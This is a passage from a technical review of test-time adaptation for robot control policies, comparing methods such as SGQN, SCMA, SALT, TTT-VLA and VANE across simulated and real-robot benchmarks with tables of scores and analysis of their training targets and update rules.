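| Change | Best frozen policy | PAD | MoVie | SCMA without reward | SCMA with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard video backgrounds | 748 (SGQN) | 159 | 58 | 317 | 841 |
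| Strong colour changes | 895 (SVEA) | 652 | 196 | 646 | 906 |
| Moving camera | 815 (SGQN) | 703 | 713 | 451 | 861 |
| A quarter of the image masked | 276 (SGQN) | 140 | 66 | 312 | 895 |

In the first three tests, the frozen policy beat every method that adapted without reward. With hard video backgrounds, SGQN scored more than twice as high as SCMA did when it adapted without reward. SCMA's average depended heavily on the object-spinning task, where it scored 769, compared with an average of 204 on the other four tasks. SGQN also beat DreamerPro, which averaged 546 after learning with reward in the video scenes.

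The averages make the gap between MoVie and SGQN with a moving camera look larger than it is. MoVie, which Yang and colleagues designed for camera changes, beat SGQN on catching, spinning and walking. It lost only on swinging up a pole, where SGQN scored 788 and MoVie scored either 167 or 196 (the paper gives both figures).

Masking part of the image tests something SGQN's training does not cover, because random overlays never hide anything completely. SGQN's average fell to 276. Without reward, SCMA scored only 36 points more and did worse than SGQN on two of the five tasks, but with reward it reached 895. These results show a weakness in SGQN's training, but they do not show that adaptation can make up for it when no reward is available.

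### How fair the comparisons are

The adaptation methods had at least 100,000 steps of experience in each changed scene, while the frozen policies had none. PAD's colour scores are an exception, as they seem to come from its original single-episode test. The SODA and SVEA papers report the same five means and standard deviations, so the four papers' colour comparisons all seem to use one set of PAD runs.

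More experience probably would not have changed PAD's ranking much. Zhou and colleagues report a return of 108 for PAD on walking with hard video backgrounds, compared with 93 in Hansen and Wang's earlier test, while SGQN scored 739.

SCMA becomes useful sooner than the step counts suggest. When it used rewards to adapt to hard video backgrounds, it reached 90% of its final score after 10 episodes on standing, 40 on walking and 180 on catching. This took between ten minutes and 6.6 hours on one graphics card. Reusing a denoiser across tasks can save some of this time. A denoiser trained on standing scored 652 on walking, compared with 722 for one trained on walking.

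Whether this delay is worthwhile depends on how long the robot will work in the same scene. If SCMA scored nothing in its first 170 episodes of swinging up a pole and 773 in each episode after that, while SGQN scored 544 in every episode, SCMA's total would overtake SGQN's after about 570 episodes. The real figure would probably be lower, because SCMA would score something while adapting.

The methods also start from different policies. PAD, SVEA and SGQN use SAC, MoVie uses TD-MPC, and SCMA uses Dreamer, which learns a world model and trains the policy on its predictions. Zhou and colleagues gave the policies used for adaptation a million training steps, twice as many as SVEA and SGQN. Their main tables do not include the Dreamer policy without adaptation, so they do not show how much of SCMA's score comes from adapting.

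Hansen and Wang's comparison of PAD with SODA is better controlled, since both methods use SAC and policies with eleven convolutional layers, and neither uses reward after training. SODA with random overlays scored higher than PAD in 18 of 20 combinations of task and visual change. PAD led by 10 and 15 points in the other two, both on the object-spinning task with new colours. PAD had only one episode to adapt, so this result applies to robots that must work immediately.

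Adaptation can also depend on anticipating the change. Zhou and colleagues tested SCMA on robot-arm tasks with changed backgrounds and lighting from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for visual generalization. They restricted the denoiser to masking parts of the image and correcting its brightness, which suits those changes. After 500,000 steps with reward, SCMA had the best score in half of the settings. But on the easier lifting test it scored 19, compared with 31 for SGQN and 69 for SRM, another augmentation method.

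### Combining preparation and adaptation

Nothing prevents a prepared policy from adapting as well. Yoneda and colleagues applied ILA's feature matching to policies that had trained with SVEA, then tested them with strong background changes. The return rose on all nine tasks, including these:

| Task | SVEA, frozen | SVEA with ILA |
|---|---|---|
| Spin an object | 391 | 943 |
| Reach a target | 75 | 624 |
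| Catch a ball in a cup | 490 | 987 |
| Swing up a pole | 269 | 612 |
| Walk | 866 | 924 |

On spinning, the frozen policy had a mean score of 391 with a standard deviation of 467 over five seeds, which suggests that some runs nearly mastered the task while others failed almost completely. After adaptation the standard deviation was 54, so ILA seems to have brought the failed runs up to the level of the others. ILA helped less on walking, where SVEA already performed well.

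Training for robustness also seems to have given ILA a better starting point. The SVEA policies averaged 732 after adaptation, compared with about 600 for policies trained with DrQ-v2, which augments images only with random shifts. Augmentation may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of policies used different reinforcement-learning algorithms. Each background stayed fixed throughout adaptation, which made this an easier test for ILA than a changing video would be.

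The strongest evidence that adaptation can still help a policy trained for robustness comes from the real UR-5 arm. Its policy had also trained with SVEA in simulation, yet it still needed ILA to reach the target reliably. Adding an adapted component does not always help as much. SCMA's denoiser nearly doubled SGQN's average score on masked images but raised its score on spinning an object only from 117 to 133.

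### Frozen policies in 2026

Recent work has extended augmentation to policies that plan with a world model. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) add random overlays to half of each training batch. They train the forward model to predict the features of the lightly altered next images, whether or not its first input had an overlay. A second loss keeps the features of overlaid images close to those of images without overlays. Adding overlays to the whole batch instead gave 48% of the full method's score on the DeepMind Control tasks.

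Park and colleagues trained every policy on clean scenes and tested it, without adaptation, under seven types of visual change from RL-ViGen:

| Frozen policy | DeepMind Control, six tasks | Robot arms, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, the base for *VIGOR* | 599 | 40 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 41 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 |
| *VIGOR* | 778 | 132 |

On the DeepMind Control tasks, *VIGOR* scored only 7% more than SVEA, a method from 2021. Its lead was larger on the robot arms, but the middle half of its scores there averaged only 59, so a minority of high scores accounts for much of its mean. The first three rows suggest that the base algorithm alone does not explain gaps of several hundred points between methods, but they cover newer algorithms and a different mix of tests than Zhou and colleagues' comparison. Park and colleagues tested no adaptation methods,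 so their results do not show whether adaptation could improve on the best frozen policies.

A repair network trained in advance can also handle some changes outside its training. When image degradations kept switching, Fang and colleagues' network raised a DreamerV3 policy's return from 562 to 730, compared with 769 on clean images. With the network, the policy kept between 70% and 97% of its clean return under six families of visual change that the network had not trained on.

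Another approach, used in *Pre-trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is to start with an encoder trained on a large image collection, which contains far more varied scenes than one training environment. Zhou and colleagues object that large pretrained models need too much computation and respond too slowly. Neither their benchmark tables nor those of Park and colleagues include a policy with a pretrained encoder, so the comparisons above do not show whether one would reduce the need for adaptation.

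Large-scale pretraining does not entirely remove the problem. Fang and colleagues ran π0.5, a policy with about three billion parameters, on a robot arm after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from the same setting. Motion blur still cut its success on two placing tasks from 100% to at most 10%.

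## Adapting vision-language-action policies

Most of the policies discussed so far are small networks that learned one task by reinforcement learning. Vision-language-action policies (VLAs) such as π0.5 can perform many tasks and are much larger. For example, two of the policies in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* build on language models with three and seven billion parameters. VLAs mostly learn by imitating the actions in recorded demonstrations, so they usually have no reward function or critic. They also lack the inverse-dynamics head that PAD trains alongside the policy, and adding one would mean repeating part of an expensive training run.

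However, many VLAs offer a training signal that the earlier policies did not. They predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and execute only the first part before predicting again from new images. According to *PACE* (2026), two imitation-learning methods, ACT and Diffusion Policy, popularized this design. Each chunk's unexecuted actions can serve as a training target for the next chunk.

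### Learning from leftover actions

*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-supervised Adaptation from Leftover Trajectories (SALT), which uses these leftover actions to adapt a VLA when its images change in the middle of a task. For example, SmolVLA, one of the policies they adapt, predicts actions 1 to 50, executes the first 8, and then predicts actions 9 to 58, so both predictions include actions 9 to 50. If the camera goes out of focus between the two predictions, the first comes from sharp images and the second from blurred ones. SALT updates the policy so that its prediction from the blurred images moves towards the earlier one.

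The older plan is slightly out of date, but it can still be better to follow than a new prediction. At 1,000 points where a disruption began, Lee and colleagues compared the leftover actions from the older plan and the new prediction with the chunk that the policy would have predicted from clean images at that moment. The median distance was 0.643 for the leftover actions and 1.294 for the new prediction.

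SmolVLA and the other policy they test, GR00T N1.7, generate chunks by flow matching. This starts with random noise and moves it in small steps, in directions predicted by a network *v*, until it becomes a sequence of actions. To train the network towards the leftover actions *Y*, SALT mixes them with noise ε:

*X* = (1 − τ)*Y* + τε

It then lowers the loss

L = E ‖ *M* ⊙ ( *v*(*X*, τ, *o*, *s*, *g*) − (ε − *Y*) ) ‖²

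Here τ is a number between 0 and 1, *o* is the current image input, *s* is the state of the robot's joints, and *g* is the instruction. The vector ε − *Y* points from the target actions to the noise, and the policy moves in the opposite direction when it generates a chunk. The mask *M* removes the positions that the old chunk did not cover, such as actions 51 to 58 in the example. *Y* stays fixed during the update.

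SALT adapts the action expert, the part of the policy that generates actions from the features, and leaves the image encoder unchanged. For each selected attention matrix *W* = *U* diag(σ) *V*ᵀ, it multiplies the singular values σ by exp(β) and learns only β, which gives 2,560 learned parameters in SmolVLA and 24,576 in GR00T. Each β must stay between −0.15 and 0.15, so no singular value can change by more than about 16%. Most earlier methods instead correct the features to suit a fixed policy head.

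The full procedure is:

```
start of episode: set every β to 0 and close the gate

at each replan:
    predict a provisional chunk from the current images
    if the image features have changed abruptly:
        open the gate for the rest of the episode
    if the gate is open and there is a previous chunk:
        Y = the unexecuted actions of the previous chunk
        5 times: update β to lower L
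        predict the chunk again with the new β
    execute the first part of the chunk and keep the rest
```

The first update after a disruption uses a plan made from clean images, which Lee and colleagues call transition anchoring. The adapted policy then produces a new chunk, whose leftover actions become the next target. These later targets come from disrupted images, but SALT carries the correction forward by keeping β from one replan to the next.

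Lee and colleagues set the gate's threshold by measuring how much the image features normally change between replans in 20 undisturbed runs. The gate mainly saves time. On clean images, SALT's average replan took 4.2 times as long as the frozen SmolVLA policy's when SALT updated at every replan, and 1.5 times as long when it used the gate. A replan with an update took 559 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 135 for the frozen policy, and the robot has to wait for the new chunk.

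Consecutive chunks can also disagree when the images are clean. *SEAM* (2026) explains that this happens because each chunk starts from different random noise and because there may be several good ways to perform a task, such as grasping an object from above or from the side. The leftover actions may therefore pull the policy away from a new plan that is just as good. Lee and colleagues found that the median disagreement between SmolVLA's chunks rose from 0.172 just before a disruption to 0.442 when it began. For GR00T it rose from 0.309 to 0.485, so more of the disagreement was unrelated to the disruption.

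### Results under five corruptions

Lee and colleagues tested SALT on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated robot-arm tasks with several stages each. Every episode began with clean images. A corruption then started 30% to 70% of the way through a normal run and lasted until the episode ended. Each corruption had 200 episodes, and the figures are success rates in per cent:

| Images | SmolVLA, frozen | SmolVLA, self-training | SmolVLA, SALT | GR00T, frozen | GR00T, self-training | GR00T, SALT |
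|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Motion blur | 63.0 | 61.0 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 25.0 | 23.5 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 41.5 | 55.5 |
| Zoom blur | 29.0 | 26.5 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.5 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 40.0 | 32.5 | 54.0 |
| Fog | 46.0 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 78.5 |
| Average of the five corruptions | 43.9 | 42.9 | 53.2 | 58.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 |

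SALT recovered about a third of the loss for both policies and barely changed their success on clean images. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of each average gain is about 2 points, so the gains of 9.3 and 7.3 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The results for individual corruptions are less certain, with standard errors of up to 5 points. GR00T gained little under motion blur and fog, where the frozen policy was already close to its clean score and the gate usually stayed closed.

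The gains were smaller on three other sets of LIBERO tasks, where the corruptions hurt performance less. Average success rose from 74.3% to 79.4% for SmolVLA and from 87.6% to 89.8% for GR00T. On one of these sets, SALT lowered GR00T's success under Gaussian blur from 87% to 81%.

Leftover actions can also help without any change to the weights. BID samples 16 action chunks and chooses one partly by how well it agrees with the previous plan. On LIBERO-10, it reached 46.0% with SmolVLA and 63.1% with GR00T, and its gain on GR00T was more than half of SALT's. But BID made each replan at least 24 times slower than with the frozen policy, while SALT made it about three times slower on corrupted images.

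### Why the policy's current output is a poor target

To test whether the leftover actions matter or whether any similar update would help, Lee and colleagues kept SALT's gate, adjustable weights and optimiser but replaced the target with the chunk that the policy had just predicted from the current images. This self-training lowered the average from 43.9% to 42.9% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 56.8% for GR00T. The drops are small enough to be due to chance, but self-training provided none of SALT's benefit.

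Training a deterministic policy on its own output with a squared error changes nothing, because the prediction already matches the target. A flow-matching policy can produce different action chunks from the same images, so self-training moves it towards whichever chunk it sampled, even if that chunk contains the error caused by the blur. The target contains no information about what the policy would have done with clean images.

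Other ways of training a policy on its own preferences have also failed. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tested a method that samples several outputs and rewards those that match the majority. This lowered the success rate of the seven-billion-parameter OpenVLA policy on all three tasks, by about 3 points on two and less than half a point on the third. The paper's own method, TT-VLA, instead takes its reward from a pretrained model that estimates task progress from images. It improved OpenVLA on all three tasks. In *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026), training a website-operating agent to be more certain of its own responses reduced its successes on one benchmark from 61 to between 23 and 36.

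A robot's own actions can be useful training targets if something outside the policy confirms that they worked. *Juno*, for example, trains its world model on all attempts in the new environment but trains the policy only on verified successes. SALT has no such check, so it relies on the older plan being better than the current prediction.

To find out how much a better target could help, Lee and colleagues trained SmolVLA on the chunk it would have predicted from clean images at the same moment, a target unavailable in real deployment. This oracle target raised success to 56.9%, and SALT achieved about 70% of the oracle's gain. Success with the oracle was still well below the policy's 71.5% score on clean images. The remaining loss may come from the small number of adjustable weights, the short updates, or details lost in the corrupted images.

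The target also has to match the current moment. Shifting the leftover actions by four steps reduced success to the frozen policy's level. Plans from another clean episode of the same task did not help either, even though they covered the same part of the episode. A robot therefore can't store a few good plans and reuse them as targets.

### When there is no clean plan

Lee and colleagues removed parts of SALT to find out how much each contributed to SmolVLA's average success:

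| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 43.9% |
| One update when the gate opens | 45.5% |
| Updates at every replan, each starting from the original weights | 45.0% |
| All updates except the one at the start of the disruption | 48.9% |
| SALT | 53.2% |

As with PAD, most of the benefit disappears if the updates do not accumulate. It is harder to explain why SALT keeps 5.0 points of its 9.3-point gain without the update at the start of the disruption (fourth row), since nearly all the later targets then come from corrupted images. Training consecutive chunks to agree might make the robot less likely to switch between plans, which would fit the smaller gain that BID achieves without training.

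But agreement between chunks is not enough when the corruption is present from the first frame. In that test, SALT updated at every replan after the first and reached 32.9% success, compared with 32.5% for the frozen policy. When the corruption instead began 10% of the way through a normal run, SALT reached 50.0%, compared with 33.5% for the frozen policy. The two tests were about equally difficult for the frozen policy, so the larger gain came from the short clean start.

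This limits SALT to a narrower problem than the one PAD was designed for. In PAD's tests, the new colours or tablecloth were there from the start, so there was no earlier plan based on familiar images. SALT suits changes that happen during a task, such as a lens fogging up or a light failing. It also assumes that the old plan is still correct, which may not be true if someone moves the target object.

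SALT also helped when the clean start ended gradually. Updating at every replan raised success from 37.6% to 46.0% when the corruption grew to full strength over eight replans. When the corruption instead cleared after eight replans, success rose from 57.2% to 64.9%, even though SALT continued updating after the clean images returned.

### SALT on a real arm

Lee and colleagues also tested SmolVLA on a real SO-101 robot arm. The three tasks were placing two toy cats in cups, putting a block in a drawer and closing it, and stacking one block and putting another in a cup. About 30% of the way through a normal run, they blurred the camera images, added artificial fog, switched off the room lights, or covered the overhead camera with a mesh. They ran 20 trials of each method for every combination of task and disruption.

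They scored progress from 0 to 1, with partial credit for completed stages. SALT raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.61 under the two digital disruptions and from 0.51 to 0.62 under the two physical ones. Switching off the lights during the stacking task left every method with almost no progress.

The frozen policy completed the task in 21 of 240 disrupted trials (9%), and SALT completed it in 47 (20%). SALT roughly doubled the completion rate but left it far below the 50% that the frozen policy achieved with clean images (30 of 60 trials). SALT never completed the drawer task under Gaussian blur or the cat task under fog, so much of its gain in progress came from trials in which the robot got further but still didn't finish.

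### Predicting the robot's state

A robot's sensors can provide a training target even when the images have been unfamiliar from the start. In *TTT-VLA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the gripper's position and whether it is open or closed as the target. They name PAD as a forerunner, but they leave the encoder and policy head unchanged and add a latent prompt, a set of trainable vectors that the policy reads alongside the images and instruction.

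During training, a separate state expert learns to predict the gripper's state from the images, instruction and latent prompt, while the action expert learns from demonstrations. At deployment, the latent prompt *z* is the only part that changes:

*z* ← *z* − η ∇_z L_state

where L_state is the error in predicting the gripper's state and η is the learning rate.

When training for a single type of robot, Zhang and colleagues update the prompt using only the state-prediction loss, and the action expert learns to use the resulting prompt. This removes the risk, present in PAD's joint training, that the gradients of the state-prediction and action losses end up opposed. If the prompt has reached a minimum of L_state, the gradient of that loss on the training data is zero, so adapting on that data would not change the prompt. In a new scene, however, a prompt that improves prediction of the gripper's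 state may not improve the actions.

The tests used SimplerEnv, a simulator for policies trained on real robot data. The first column gives the success rate of π0.5 after ordinary fine-tuning, and the others add the latent prompt and then adaptation:

| Test | Fine-tuned π0.5 | With latent prompt, frozen | With adapted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm | 51.1% | 63.5% | 67.4% |
| Google robot, scenes matched to real ones | 67.5% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
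| Google robot, varied scenes | 58.1% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| WidowX arm, trained on data from nine robot types | 22.8% | 28.5% | 31.6% |

On the WidowX arm, training with the latent prompt added 12.4 points before any adaptation, and adaptation added another 3.9. Comparing the final policy only with ordinary π0.5 would therefore make adaptation seem about four times as useful as it was. On the Google robot, the total gain was smaller, and most of it came from adaptation.

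The 3.9-point gain is also uncertain. Over 800 WidowX episodes, adaptation turned 145 failures into successes and 114 successes into failures. If the episodes were independent and changes in either direction were equally likely, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. However, the episodes reused only 24 starting layouts, so they were not fully independent. The policy also generates its actions from random noise, so some outcomes would probably have changed on a rerun without adaptation.

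To look for the cause, Zhang and colleagues fixed the random noise and compared individual runs of the adapted and unadapted policies. In one, the two policies moved almost identically until the gripper grasped a carrot. The unadapted policy then kept pushing down against the table, while the adapted one lifted the carrot. They found similar changes at other transitions between stages of a task. These changes make some sense for a prompt trained on the gripper's state, but that does not explain why the new prompt also caused failures.

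TTT-VLA adapts between episodes, using about 800 stored attempts on most tests and 2,000 on the varied Google scenes. These attempts include failures and need no success labels, but the robot has to make them before it can adapt. Optimising the prompt then takes 15 to 30 minutes on eight large graphics cards. When Zhang and colleagues instead updated the prompt after each new observation, success fell sharply and the prompt tended to collapse. They suspect that the batch size of one was the cause, which would be consistent with the damage Bodnar and colleagues found when they ran PAD on single transitions for a long time.

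The benefit may not carry over to other policies. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that adapting a similar prompt on a different VLA lowered average success from 64.3% to 63.9% on WidowX and from 73.6% to 70.7% on the Google robot. Zhang and colleagues did not test TTT-VLA on a real robot.

### Comparing predicted and actual images

Some VLAs predict a future image before choosing an action, which gives them a target as soon as the robot reaches that moment. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this in *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their method, T³VF, adapts a policy called Mantis. At time *t*, Mantis predicts the image four steps ahead. The robot acts, the camera records the actual image *o_t+4*, and T³VF lowers the error

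L = ℓ_img( *ô_t+4*, *o_t+4* )

where *ô* is the predicted image and ℓ_img is the image loss used in training. Each update averages this loss over four pairs and changes only Mantis's query tokens, a small set of trainable inputs. Because the actions depend on the predicted image, a better prediction can lead to better actions. The camera image is a fixed target, which rules out the constant solution described earlier.

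However, the actual image also shows the result of the policy's mistakes. If Mantis correctly predicts the gripper closing around a cup but the arm misses, training on the actual image would teach it to expect a miss. To reduce this risk, T³VF samples five actions at each step and measures how much they differ. It uses an image pair only if this variation is in the lowest 30% of values from the last ten steps. The reasoning is that when the sampled actions agree, a prediction error more likely comes from the visual part of the policy. The filter can still let through mistakes that the policy makes consistently.

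Park and colleagues tested T³VF on LIBERO-Plus, which changes LIBERO in seven ways. They compared a version of Mantis that had trained on such changes with one that had trained only on ordinary LIBERO. These are the success rates on the four changes that affect mainly the images, followed by the average for all seven:

| Change | Trained on changes, frozen | Trained on changes, T³VF | Ordinary training, frozen | Ordinary training, T³VF |
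|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image noise | 47.4% | 48.2% | 45.9% | 44.8% |
| Background | 60.3% | 63.0% | 28.9% | 28.7% |
| Camera | 50.5% | 55.3% | 39.2% | 41.5% |
| Light | 67.8% | 72.4% | 62.5% | 62.3% |
| All seven changes | 49.3% | 52.1% | 39.8% | 40.3% |

T³VF raised the average over the four visual changes by 3.2 points when the policy had been trained on such changes, but by only 0.2 points after ordinary training, when the changes were unfamiliar. Training on the changes helped far more than adaptation, raising the frozen policy's average over all seven changes from 39.8% to 49.3%.

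The evidence for the filter is weaker. Park and colleagues tested it with changes to the robot's starting state, which affect both the images and the correct actions. The success rate was 29.0% without updates, 29.8% with unfiltered updates and 28.6% with a fixed limit on the variation. The adaptive limit raised it to 31.8%. These differences are small and come from only one kind of change, so it is unclear how much the filter would help with others. The filter did save time, with an episode taking about 1.3 times as long as with the frozen policy, compared with 1.7 times for unfiltered updates.

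Robots can also gather images for adaptation before starting the task. *WorldAgen* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot explore with random actions, then updates a network shared by image prediction and action prediction, keeping the final layers that output the actions fixed. Average success on LIBERO rose from 75.5% to 79.0%, mostly because of gains in putting a mug in a microwave (35% to 60%) and putting soup and a box in a basket (70% to 85%). Success on another task fell from 60% to 50%. On CALVIN, where the robot has to complete five instructions in a row, the average number completed rose only from 3.87 to 3.93.

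Without learning to predict images during training, the same type of policy succeeded in 46.5% of LIBERO episodes. Learning to predict images added 29 points before deployment, while the later updates added 3.5.

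## When to update and which updates to keep

When a robot adapts its policy at test time, each update changes its actions, which change the camera images used for the next update. A bad update can therefore produce data that makes later updates worse. An image classifier's test-time updates, by contrast, don't affect which images it receives next.

It can also make the self-supervised loss misleading. When the contrast is halved for the cart from the earlier examples, the loss is *a*²(1 − 0.5*w*)², where *a* is the action and *w* is the encoder's weight. With the original *w* = 1, each move covers 25% of the remaining distance. If a bad update cuts *w* to 0.1, each move covers only 2.5%. Yet the loss from the same position falls to about 1/28 of its old value, because errors in predicting a tiny action are also tiny. The gradient also shrinks by a factor of about 50, so the cart would recover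 slowly under plain gradient descent.

The loss can therefore fall during deployment even when control isn't improving. Comparing the old and new weights on the same transitions is fairer. For any fixed action, the loss is 3.6 times higher at *w* = 0.1 than at *w* = 1, so this comparison would reveal the bad update.

ILA (Yoneda et al.) and TTT-VLA (Zhang et al.) avoid the feedback by collecting all the data before adapting, so the updates can't affect the data used to compute them. However, the robot doesn't benefit until it has finished collecting and optimising.

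### How VANE tests an update

Ji and colleagues introduced VANE in August 2026 to let a vision-language-action policy adapt while it works, but only through updates that have passed a test. Like TTT-VLA, VANE changes a latent prompt and keeps the policy's weights fixed.

VANE has a bank of eight prompts instead of one. A small network called a router picks two prompts based on the policy's summary of the current image and instruction, then mixes them. At deployment the router stays fixed and only the prompts can change.

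The bank is meant to address the uneven results of using a single prompt. On four WidowX tasks, one saved version of a policy succeeded in 64.1% of attempts without adaptation. Adapting one prompt on all four tasks lowered this to 63.3%, while adapting a separate prompt for each task raised it to 66.1%. Ji and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks need conflicting corrections. Results from other combinations of tasks fit that explanation less well. A single prompt adapted only on the carrot and eggplant tasks raised the four-task average by 4.1 points, twice the gain from separate prompts. It also raised cube-stacking success by 5.2 points, without any data from that task.

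The self-supervised task is to predict the features of the camera image eight steps later. A frozen video encoder, V-JEPA 2, turns the current and later images into features *Z_t* and *Z_t+8*. A prediction network takes *Z_t*, the mixed prompt and a representation of the action, and outputs an estimate *Ẑ_t+8*. The loss is the mean squared difference between *Ẑ_t+8* and *Z_t+8*. Because the encoder is frozen, changing the prompts cannot change the target, which rules out the constant solution where every image has the same features.

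VANE proposes an update only when the policy's attention, the weighting it gives to different parts of its input, changes much more between two steps than it has recently. Ji and colleagues examined one cube-stacking run, in which attention changed sharply when the gripper touched and closed on the cube, and again after the grasp. They did not measure how reliably this trigger detects such moments.

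The procedure at deployment is:

```
at each control step:
    if a trial copy is waiting and a new image pair is ready:
        measure the loss of the live prompts and of the copy
        after 4 pairs: accept or discard the copy
    choose an action with the live prompts
    if attention has changed abruptly and no copy is waiting:
        copy the live prompts
        take one gradient step on the copy
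    carry out the action
```

The gradient step uses a focused loss, which covers only the 32 image patches with the most attention. For the test, VANE gives the old and new prompts the same images and the same random noise, and computes the relative improvement

R = (L_old − L_new) / L_old

for the focused loss and for the loss over the whole image. It accepts the copy only if

R_focus > 0,  R_whole ≥ 0,  and the focused loss improves on more than half of the pairs

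With four pairs, the last condition requires at least three improvements. If the copy passes, VANE replaces the live prompts and the optimiser's stored state together. If it fails, or the episode ends first, VANE discards both updates.

### What the acceptance rule measures

The copy never controls the robot during the test, so it can't lower its loss by making the robot move less. The rule would have rejected the cart's bad update.

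But all three conditions concern prediction loss, not task success. In the earlier example where the contrast halves and the brightness rises, changing *w* from 1 to 2 lowers the loss on every transition in which the cart moves, so the update would pass even though it makes a cart that starts at its target leave faster. Similarly, a prompt could pass because it helps the model predict that the gripper will miss a cup. The test also can't show what the robot would do with the new prompts, because the robot uses the old ones for every action until the new ones pass.

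The test also feeds the prediction network a zero action mixed with noise instead of the action the robot took. A prompt could therefore pass by better predicting the scene's usual motion, without capturing the effects of particular actions.

Other sensors can give more direct evidence of whether the task is succeeding. *EWAM* (2026), another method for online robot adaptation, triggers a correction when its prediction error is unusually high and after a collision or an empty grasp. It treats a grasp as false if the model's confidence in the grasp is above 0.85 but the contact force is below 0.15 newtons. This check can catch a missed cup even when the images matched the prediction, but it covers only failures that the sensors can detect.

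### VANE's results

On WidowX, VANE succeeded in 71.2% of attempts, 3.2 points more than a baseline with one prompt, adapted in advance on the same prediction task. Ji and colleagues also tested the parts separately. These are success rates in per cent, averaged over four saved versions of each policy:

| Robot | Prediction target | Prompts | No updates | Adapted in advance | Every update kept | Tested updates |
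|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX | robot state | one | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| WidowX | robot state | bank | 67.5 | 68.1 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| WidowX | future features | one | 67.5 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 69.0 |
| WidowX | future features | bank | 70.7 | 69.4 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| Google robot | robot state | one | 73.6 | 70.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Google robot | robot state | bank | 72.3 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
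| Google robot | future features | one | 64.2 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| Google robot | future features | bank | 70.1 | 70.2 | 70.5 | 70.4 |

Most of the 3.2-point gain came from training. The policy with the full bank succeeded in 70.7% of attempts before any update, and adaptation added another 0.5 points. In the other three WidowX rows, tested updates added between 1.3 and 1.6 points.

On the Google robot, their effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.1. Predicting the robot's state with one prompt gave the best result there, 3.6 points ahead of the full method. The full method beat its own baseline, 70.4% to 64.6%, but only because of the task where the robot puts an object in a drawer. On the other three tasks it was behind, 72.4% to 73.6%.

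To measure the test's effect, Ji and colleagues kept the attention trigger but accepted every proposed update. With one prompt and future prediction on WidowX, success was 67.3% without the test, about the same as with no updates, and 69.0% with it. Choosing when to update did not help by itself. SALT's gate similarly saves computation without raising success.

The trigger saves a lot of computation. Updating on every available pair took an average of 45,824 backward passes per evaluation, while VANE took 612, plus 4,831 forward passes for the tests. Ji and colleagues do not report how much time this saved.

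VANE accepted only 19.4% of the proposals. If each of the four pairs were an independent coin flip, a useless update would improve at least three of them 31% of the time, before the other two conditions were applied. The acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that a typical proposal improved later predictions.

The accepted updates were also tiny. About 119 of the 612 proposals passed, and each was a single step with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. Together they would move each number in the prompt by about 0.00001, whereas the numbers in the bank started training with a standard deviation of 0.02. A change that small could still alter a close decision, but so could the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. If each of the four evaluations had 800 episodes, as in Zhang and colleagues' WidowX test, the standard error of the 1.7-point benefit from testing would be about 1.2 points.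 The gains in all four WidowX rows make a real benefit more plausible, though the Google results add little support.

### Online updates on a walking robot

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, from October 2026, reports more encouraging results for updates that a robot keeps without testing. However, its policy receives 49 numbers instead of images. These include joint angles, velocities, the previous action and the commanded speed. The study is therefore evidence about updating in closed loop, but not about visual shifts.

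At each time step the robot acts first and adapts afterwards, without rewards. The full method, TEMPO, extends the frozen-critic baseline described earlier. Every 128 steps it updates the whole policy to lower

L = −mean[ *Q*(*o*, *a*) + λ*H*(*o*, *a*) ]

where *Q* is the critic's predicted future reward, *H* is the entropy (spread) of that prediction, and λ is 0.5. The entropy term is meant to stop the policy from chasing overconfident predictions. TEMPO also stores up to 16,000 observations, favouring those where the critic expects little reward, so each batch can draw on much more than the latest moment.

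In simulation, on rough ground with a heavy load on the robot's body, the reward was 7.8 without adaptation, 9.9 with the baseline and 14.6 with TEMPO. On a real Go2 robot dog with weights on its legs, four minutes of adaptation raised the average score for following speed commands from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150. The score improved for all five commands tested.

The researchers also tested for forgetting by making a simulated load steadily heavier while the robot adapted, then removing it. The adapted policy immediately matched the original, and adapting with no load made no measurable difference. PAD, by comparison, slightly lowered returns in its training environment. TEMPO's small, infrequent updates may explain part of the difference, but the two methods also use different losses and observations.

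### Weights, step sizes and resets

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing which part of a robot's policy to adapt. Local updates preserve more of the original system but can correct only what the chosen part affects. Direct changes to the policy can correct more, but they depend on a reliable signal to prevent harmful drift. The methods covered here make very different choices:

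| Method | What changes | Learning rate | When it updates | How long changes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | encoder and self-supervised head | 10⁻³ on most control tasks, 10⁻⁵ in the maze | every time step | until the episode ends |
| ILA | encoder | 10⁻⁶ for the dynamics loss | before the task | throughout the task |
| MoVie | encoder, with added transformer blocks | 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶, and 10⁻⁵ for the blocks | 32 times per time step | across episodes |
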